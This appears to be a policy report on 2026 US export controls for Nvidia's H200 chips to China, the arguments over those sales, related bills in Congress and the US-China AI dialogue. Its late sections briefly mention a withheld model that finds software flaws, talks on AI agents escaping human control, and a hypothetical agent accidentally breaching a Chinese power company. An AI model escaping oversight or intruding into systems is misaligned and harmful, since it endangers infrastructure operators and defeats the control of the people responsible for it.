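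Washington did extend one of its concessions. Under the Busan truce, it had suspended the affiliates rule, which covers subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, for a year, until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued the suspension for only two more months, until 10 January 2027. This kept the rule from taking effect just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen later in November, and left Washington free to bring it back soon afterwards.

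The outlook for chip sales worsened in the days before that trip. Huang resigned, the US government issued a rule against renting American chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia announced that its shipments had stopped. PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the dispute over Huang was adding to the rivalry. The two governments are not known to have reached an agreement on the H200 in Washington or Shenzhen.

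### Chinese companies and chips abroad

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips abroad, including Blackwell chips, often in Southeast Asia. The export rules mainly covered where a chip went and who received it, and a company could train a model on chips in Malaysia without receiving any.

American subsidiaries of Chinese companies helped supply these data centres. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California server maker. The US government put Inspur, the Chinese parent of Aivres, on the Entity List in 2023. Aivres itself was not listed, so it could keep dealing in Nvidia's best chips.

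Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion in advanced technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Blackwell chips. The newspaper found that the machines ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. It based its account on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and on visits to sites in China, Southeast Asia and California.

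Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo replied that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners, which work with it to comply with US export rules.

This one company handled $3 billion in Blackwell machines, more than the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in its best quarter. The two figures cover different periods, and the value of a server includes more than its chips. But Chinese developers were clearly getting a good deal of American computing power without H200 licences, and some of it was better than the H200.

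The suspended affiliates rule was meant to close such gaps. The November rule instead restricted data centres based on the customers they served.

### The rule of 16 November

BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated 15 November, filed it for public inspection the next day and put it into effect on 19 November. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It also said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Writing export controls is BIS's own job, so this suggests that the push for tighter rules came from outside the agency that was approving the H200 sales.

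*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the new requirements. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to customers from other countries under a US arms embargo and from Macau.

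"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. With the scores calculated earlier, that works out at:

- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 chips

The limit is low compared with what the large Chinese companies use. The 10,000 H200s that Tencent reportedly received have about 13 times as much processing power as the limit allows.

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 B200s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rental comes to 36 million TPP, three times the limit, so the Malaysian company needs a licence for the change of use, even though it already has the chips. It cannot avoid this by splitting the work across several sites that share resources as a single system, because the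 rule counts such "linked data centers" together.

A Chinese customer might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That could be enough for many small jobs, such as answering users' requests, but it would be much less useful for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal "significant but contestable". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

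BIS also began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared that companies there would divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if they meet certain conditions, but the exporter must report the shipments. Shipments like those of Aivres to Southeast Asia would therefore face new restrictions based on both destination and customer. A subsidiary of a blacklisted company is still not on the Entity List itself.

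The changes Morrison Foerster describes leave the January policy on the H200 in place, so BIS could still license the chip for sale to China. The new rule also gave Chinese companies more reason to want it. If they can no longer rent chips abroad, they will have to use more Chinese chips or persuade Beijing to let in more H200s.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." This went further than Nvidia's earlier forecasts, which had only left out possible sales there.

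Kress had taken over from Huang the week before. Reuters reported that Huang resigned while facing allegations about personal relationships, including one with an alleged Chinese spy.

Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it would start again. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) treated the announcement as the end of Trump and Huang's arrangement. That may prove right, but Kress did not say so. Reuters wrote only that the halt raised doubts about the arrangement's future.

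One likely reason for the halt is that Beijing was not letting the chips in. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little to gain by sending more and paying duty on them. But this had been true for months, so it does not explain why the company announced the halt that week.

Changes at Nvidia explain the timing better. The company announced on the same day that its board would set up a committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang had argued in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". With Huang gone and Congress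 paying close attention, his successors could remove a political problem by giving up about 2 percent of data-centre revenue.

The new US rule is a weaker explanation, because Nvidia already needed a licence for every H200 it sent to China. The board may still have taken the rule as a sign that Washington was becoming less tolerant of such sales.

This was the first time Nvidia, rather than one of the two governments, had announced an end to the shipments. Even if Beijing dropped its objections, Chinese companies could not get more H200s under the licences unless Nvidia reversed its decision.

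### Huang's return and testimony

Nvidia reinstated Huang by 1 December at the latest, when he appeared as chief executive for the closed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. He testified in public before a Senate committee two days later, according to ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).

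House members were not satisfied with their interview of Huang, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) describes him as largely evasive and says he repeatedly answered "I don't know". It also says his answers showed a close relationship with the White House, which is consistent with his account of bargaining with Trump over the 25 percent payment.

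Nvidia had vouched for its Chinese buyers in its licence applications, so the members had good reason to want a clear account of how it checks where its chips go, even though a chief executive cannot be expected to remember the details of every application.

Huang's return made it less certain that the halt would last, because he still wanted to sell in China. But as of 5 December there was no sign that Nvidia had resumed shipments or withdrawn Kress's statement, and its forecast for the quarter to January still included no revenue from China.

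## Whether selling the H200 to China helps or harms the United States

Supporters and opponents of the H200 sales both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Supporters emphasise the world's reliance on American technology as the source of that lead, while opponents emphasise America's much larger supply of compute. Selling a chip to a Chinese company increases both China's reliance on Nvidia and China's supply of compute, so the effect on the American lead depends largely on how many chips are sold.

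### The case for selling

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) argues that the United States does best when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. Selling China an older chip such as the H200 fits both principles.

Administration officials also stressed the chip's age. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the plan was to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", and Lutnick had earlier defended the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

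Supporters hope that sales will keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software. Developers in other countries also use Chinese models, and if those models run best on Nvidia's chips, these developers have a reason to buy them. If Chinese companies can only get Huawei's chips, they will adapt their models to those chips, which could help Huawei sell abroad. Supporters also say that Chinese revenue would help pay for Nvidia's research.

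The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, bases its argument mainly on Huawei's home market. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) points out that when Trump reopened H20 sales, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. It concludes that "the American ban had been achieving exactly what China wanted," which was a market reserved for Chinese chipmakers.

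### The case against selling

McGuire argues that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The compute needed to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country that is short of chips falls further behind each year. China cannot make enough chips itself, and selling it the H200 would ease that shortage.

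Opponents also say that China's army and intelligence services would benefit, whatever the buyers promise. In December 2025, a group of Democratic senators warned that the chips would help China build deadlier weapons and carry out cyberattacks on American companies and infrastructure. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China committee opposed the sales. John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman at the time, predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology and then try to drive the company out of business.

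In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Huang does.

McGuire also worries about the precedent. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, he calculates that extending BIS's 50 percent export cap to Blackwell chips could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. He estimates that this would add more than 1,000 percent to the compute China would install that year using only its own chips.

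The two sides compare the H200 with different chips. It is old next to Blackwell, but at the time of Trump's decision it had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip. The comparison with Huawei matters more in judging what a sale adds to Chinese AI, because a Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 cannot legally import a Blackwell instead.

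### How far compute limits Chinese AI

Chinese developers agree with McGuire that they need more chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, and the latest example McGuire cites is its December 2025 technical paper. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in China's debate, which argues that the country will fall well behind the United States without the best foreign chips. The strongest evidence is that Chinese companies placed orders for about $54 billion worth of H200s within weeks of Trump's announcement.

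*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total, counting smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

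More compute lets an AI company test more ideas and serve more customers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research, rather than for training or running its public models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

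A supporter of sales can reply that the ban never stopped China from getting advanced chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips with the processing power of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. An H200 is no faster at arithmetic than an H100, so that is more processing power than the 580,000 H200s that BIS approved would provide. Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it says its median is somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates.

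Smuggling weakens the case for a ban, but it does not make licensed sales harmless. Licensed chips would add to the smuggled ones unless buyers gave up smuggling, and smugglers can also supply Blackwells, which licensed sellers cannot. Even with smuggling, China has had far less compute than the United States.

### What 580,000 chips amount to

On processing performance alone, the H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 equal about 3.9 million H20s:

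- 580,000 × 1,979 ÷ 296 = about 3.9 million

The Institute for Progress estimated that customers had installed about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. The approved H200s would therefore have 2.7 times the combined processing power of those H20s.

This calculation is a fair guide to training but a poor one to inference. By memory bandwidth, the same order equals only about 700,000 H20s:

- 580,000 × 4.8 ÷ 4.0 = 696,000

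It also leaves out price. The institute puts an H20 at $11,500, while Chinese companies agreed to pay about $27,000 for an H200. H20s therefore offer almost twice the memory bandwidth for the same money, so a company that only wanted to answer users' requests might sensibly prefer them.

Neither figure covers software, electricity or the connections between chips, all of which affect how much work a data centre can do. Both also count chips that BIS approved, most of which never arrived. The roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China from late July to late October have about as much processing power as 600,000 H20s.

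### Three estimates of the effect on the American lead

The Institute for Progress published its estimate the day before Trump announced the sales. It compared how much compute the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026, ignoring older chips. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell, but would get only 70 percent as much compute. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and for some smuggled Blackwells. In some of its nine scenarios, factories made H200s for China instead of some Blackwells for American customers.

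The institute found that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.3 and 4 times, or to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies made full use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

In an estimate also from December 2025, McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s in 2026. He multiplied the number of chips by each chip's total processing performance and compared the result with Huawei's expected output. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he assumed that Huawei would make two million chips that year, well above public projections. He still found that China would gain more compute in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each could build a data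 centre three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

After BIS published the export cap, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated how many chips it would allow in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). CNAS started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them in the United States. Half of those US sales is 850,000 chips, and adding AMD's MI325X brought the cap to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS averaged two forecasts to estimate China's own 2026 production at 390,000 H200-equivalents, so exports up to the cap would have more than tripled China's new supply. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the cap slightly higher, at up to one million chips.

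### What happened to the estimates

All three estimates describe much larger sales than took place. In McGuire's estimate, four companies each receive 750,000 H200s, but BIS limited each buyer to 75,000. Nvidia's sales from late July to late October were about 3 percent of the three million in McGuire's estimate. They were also far below the institute's scenario of unlimited sales.

CNAS was nearly right about the total, though partly by luck. BIS approved about 880,000 chips. By CNAS's figures, AMD's share of the cap was equivalent to only about 41,000 H200s, but BIS approved AMD chips equivalent to almost 400,000. Either AMD had sold far more of these chips in the United States than CNAS thought, or BIS approved more than its cap allowed. CNAS had warned that the administration could exceed the cap.

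China also seems to have made more chips than CNAS expected. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei alone would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, with the processing power of 880,000 H100s. That is more than twice CNAS's figure for the whole country, and it roughly halves the relative effect of exports. Sales up to the cap would about double the processing power Huawei adds, whereas CNAS's figure implied they would more than triple what China adds. McGuire and IAPS both estimated in early 2026 that exports near the cap would increase China's new processing power by 250 percent or more. Those estimates now look too high for the same reason.

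The table uses Epoch AI's figures to recalculate the effect for different numbers of H200s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to be equivalent to 23 million H100s. The table compares this with Huawei's output plus the imported chips, counting each H200 as one H100.

| H200s delivered to China in 2026 | Huawei's output plus H200s, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|
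| None | 880,000 | 26 |
| 89,000 (estimated sales, late July to late October) | 969,000 | 24 |
| 580,000 (approved by May) | 1.46 million | 16 |
| 890,000 (CNAS's estimate of the cap) | 1.77 million | 13 |
| 3 million (McGuire's assumption) | 3.88 million | 6 |

This is a rough comparison of Huawei and Nvidia rather than of two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and the figures leave out other American and Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and rented ones. But it shows that the number of chips sold matters more than whether the United States permits sales at all. Actual deliveries barely changed the ratio. The approved chips would have added the equivalent of two thirds of Huawei's output and still left Nvidia far ahead, while sales in the millions would have closed most of the gap.

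The Carnegie Endowment likewise wrote in December 2025 that what mattered was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand chips or several million. CNAS, which opposes the sales, also accepted that the American lead would keep widening if exports stayed fixed while American compute tripled each year.

The H200 could matter more to China after 2026. About a third of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 depend on high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and the stockpile is running out. If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

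### Whether imports would hold back Huawei

The 580,000 approved H200s would have cost about $15.7 billion, more than the $12 billion that Huawei was projected to earn from AI chips in 2026. In the strongest version of ITIF's argument, Chinese companies would have paid for the H200s by cutting their orders from Huawei, which would have hurt Huawei badly.

The Institute for Progress argues, however, that H200s would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips, because Huawei cannot meet demand. Epoch AI's later work supports this, finding that a shortage of memory, rather than of customers, was limiting Huawei's production.

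Beijing can also guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by requiring companies to buy them. The institute expected China to keep doing this whatever the United States decided. It cited a forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would raise its production for Huawei about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. China was unlikely to abandon that expansion just because the United States had offered it an older chip.

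ITIF's argument may become stronger as Huawei's production grows, because Huawei would have more sales to lose to foreign competition. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in memory supply to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so the two companies would not be competing on equal terms.

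The hope of keeping Chinese developers on CUDA has a similar weakness. According to the institute, the Chinese authorities made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips even though the company already owned advanced Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. The failure shows that leaving CUDA is hard, as supporters of the sales say, but also that Beijing will make developers try while they still have Nvidia chips. Sales probably slow the move to Huawei's software but are unlikely to stop it.

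### Whether promises against military use can be enforced

Chinese buyers must promise to keep the H200 away from the army and to check who uses it. Supporters of the sales can point to these conditions and to Nvidia's staff and software for detecting diversion. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that was diverting them to China, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

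CNAS calls the conditions "almost entirely unenforceable". A buyer can hide who is behind an order, and can move the chips to another company once they are in China. Researchers found in 2024 that Huawei had probably used the company Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC, which was not allowed to make them for Huawei. If Chinese officials asked Alibaba to give the army access to its data centres, Chinese law would require Alibaba to help, and the company would be unlikely to report this to Washington.

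McGuire adds that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a promise was knowingly false. He thinks the rule would block most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully, because no exporter could honestly vouch for such buyers.

Better tracking would solve part of the problem. A chip that reports its location could reveal that someone had moved it to a military site, but not that an officer was using it remotely over the internet.

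Even a buyer that kept every promise could help the Chinese military indirectly, because the military can use models that civilian companies trained on the chips. IAPS reports that scholars have documented dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The military's aims include surveillance, battlefield decision support and deepfakes for psychological operations. CNAS cites research showing that almost three quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

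The opponents are therefore right that the promises offer little protection. How much the H200 would add to China's military power is less clear. The army can already download DeepSeek's models and run them on a modest number of chips, which smugglers or Huawei could supply. More H200s would mainly help it by letting civilian developers train better models. Cyberattacks may be an exception, because attackers with more compute can run more copies of a model against more targets.

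### Nvidia's revenue and American supply

The argument that Chinese sales pay for American research depends on how large the Chinese market is. Huang's estimate of $100 billion a year would be more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue at its October-quarter rate, but licensed sales that quarter were only about 2 percent of revenue.

More orders from China also add little revenue if Nvidia can already sell everything it makes. CNAS reports that the head of TSMC described its advanced manufacturing capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026. Making H200s for China can therefore mean making fewer Blackwells for the United States or its allies.

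This objection does not apply to chips that Nvidia had already made. Its stock of about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 was larger than the number BIS approved by May, so Nvidia could have filled those orders without taking anything from American customers. The objection became more relevant in March 2026, when Huang said Nvidia was restarting production for China.

### The chip bills in Congress

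By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on chips, but none had become law. Its leaders planned to include them in the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that lawmakers were moving the three measures into the defence bill. In November, news of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent made the measures more likely to pass, according to lawmakers and advocates in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

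Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the chip measures in the defence bill for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve their inclusion, and that Congress could release the text within days. Congress would still have to pass the bill and send it to Trump.

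The AI Overwatch Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks champions, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS does not license those sales now, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from allowing them. The act would not ban the H200, but it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, probably including the H200. The act also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centres, as the BIS rule of November 2026 does.

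The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to have exporters track advanced chips after they leave the country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips as the possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this."

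Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's recent actions support his account. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

Tracking could also make the H200 harder to sell in China, where regulators have already raised fears of hidden functions in Nvidia's chips.

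The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give US partners 150 days to align their own rules. A ban on the H200 helps Huawei less if the company cannot get the machines to make more chips. The Institute for Progress based its low forecasts of Chinese production on the assumption that such controls would stay in place and become stricter.

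In 2025 Nvidia helped to defeat an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, by lobbying with White House support to remove it from that year's defence bill. BIS later borrowed some of the act's ideas for its January rule, including protection for American buyers' orders. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks accused Huang of spending $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claiming to support it.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the government as well as Nvidia. She said in her opening statement that a main question was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

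### What China's refusal does to both cases

Both sides of the debate expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers if Washington let them. The companies tried to, but the Chinese government held them back.

This is a serious problem for the case for selling. Beijing kept Huawei's market protected after the United States lifted its ban. ITIF had already noticed that China preferred its own chips even when they were worse, but that preference is a reason to doubt that American permission could win the market back. Nvidia also cannot keep developers on CUDA with chips they are not allowed to buy. Permission may still have a smaller benefit, because Chinese developers who are short of compute can now blame Beijing as well as Washington.

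The refusal also undermines some of the opponents' predictions. In December 2025, McGuire called China's rejection of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered a much better chip, and Beijing held that back too. The Institute for Progress correctly predicted that Chinese companies would want the H200, but not that their government would restrict it. The large gains in Chinese compute that McGuire and the institute had warned about did not happen in 2026.

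Chinese developers clearly need the chips, but the government seems to have decided that building a domestic industry mattered more than meeting that need. That decision could change, though CNAS pointed out in January that Beijing could still cut off imports of American chips once it no longer needed them.

As long as the United States allows the sales, Beijing can keep rationing the H200 to the developers that need it most. The United States would then get little revenue and little loyalty to Nvidia's software, while the chips would go where they help Chinese AI most. The small deliveries of 2026 fit this pattern. The harm was limited at that scale, but BIS had approved more than 450,000 H200s that were still unsold when Nvidia stopped shipping.

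## How export controls shaped the agreement on AI talks

Trump and Xi also agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The United States was now asking China to help manage the dangers of powerful models while trying to keep China from getting the chips to build them. Officials rarely connected the two policies in public, so most of the evidence for a link is indirect. That evidence suggests that export controls helped keep the talks narrow but had less to do with the decision to hold them.

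### What the two governments agreed in May

Bessent gave the first description of the agreement on 14 May, during the summit. He said that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Non-state actors are criminals, terrorists and other groups that are not governments.

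Trump was vaguer when Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether the two countries had agreed on guardrails, meaning limits or safety measures for AI. He said they had talked about it, but that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. When reporters on the flight home on 15 May asked what kind of guardrails he meant, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", and said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on them, The Next Web reported.

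Neither government's main summary of the summit mentioned AI, chips or the planned talks. Late on 15 May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Wang Yi's long briefing, which lists eight fields for more exchanges, including military relations and tourism, but not AI. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing, beef, poultry and rare earths. It omits AI, although Bessent had called the AI protocol one of the summit's three most important achievements.

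On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. This was broader than Bessent's version, and Guo did not mention non-state actors.

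Neither government published a text, an agenda or a list of participants. They had agreed to talk, but not on any particular guardrail.

### Claude Mythos and the return to talks

On 7 April, five weeks before the summit, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown security flaws in software. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because attackers could use the same ability to break into computer systems. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks.

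Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. The programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Beijing therefore had reason to worry about a model that could find weaknesses in software Chinese companies used, since those companies could not use the model to protect themselves.

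Chinese experts had wanted talks before Mythos, however. According to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January for the two governments to resume them. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The Trump administration, according to Geopolitechs, had shown little interest in safety talks and dealt with China on AI mainly through chip controls. Mythos probably did more to change minds in Washington than in Beijing.

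Since early 2025, American officials had also accused Chinese developers of copying American models by training their own on large numbers of the models' answers. These accusations are a weaker explanation for the talks, because they were against established Chinese companies, whereas Bessent described a protocol aimed at non-state actors. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, included "model theft" among the subjects on which the two governments might agree limits, but neither government listed it.

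### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The two governments had held formal AI talks once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected strongly to American pressure on their AI industry, including the controls on chips. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but Geopolitechs notes that it produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules.

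MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. As a result, they write, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, but that the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator also took part. The delegations may therefore have differed mainly in who led them.

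Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China credits the Geneva meeting with helping make that statement possible. The statement was a nonbinding declaration that each government could follow whatever the other did. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### A slow start and the June order

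Bessent said the new talks could begin "within the next four to eight weeks". On 14 July, eight weeks after China's confirmation on 19 May, MacCarthy and Schonander were still describing the dialogue as "proposed", and mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. The first reported talks took place on 20 September, almost 18 weeks after the confirmation.

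During the delay, the US government extended export controls from chips to AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, but it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

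Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to build a model like Mythos, while the June order stopped people abroad from using Mythos itself. The order applied to foreigners in general, not only to China. It also served the purpose Bessent had described in May, keeping dangerous models away from hostile groups, without needing China's help.

The order probably made the talks harder by showing how quickly Washington could cut off access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a setback for stable AI governance in the United States. They think Chinese institutions might benefit from using American models to defend their systems, but accept Triolo's view that such access had become "politically radioactive". There is no public evidence that the order caused the delay. Preparing a new dialogue can take months, and the two governments also had Iran and a trade truce to deal with.

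### The dialogue and incident channel of September

The two sides finally discussed AI at a trade meeting in New York on 20 September, where Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. A Chinese state television headline, listed beside an article by Yuyuan Tantian, cites China's Commerce Ministry as calling this the first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under the May agreement.

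Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's knowledge, while users of a closed model have to go through the company that controls it. This difference matters a great deal for a protocol about non-state actors, because a criminal group that might never get into Mythos can already download a Chinese open-weight model.

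After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides would set up a formal channel, including an emergency hotline, and meet again in Shenzhen in November. The aim was a common understanding of major risks, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping human control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is set for "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both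 governments also promised a communication channel for AI incidents.

The incident channel was the first specific commitment to come out of the May agreement. It could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

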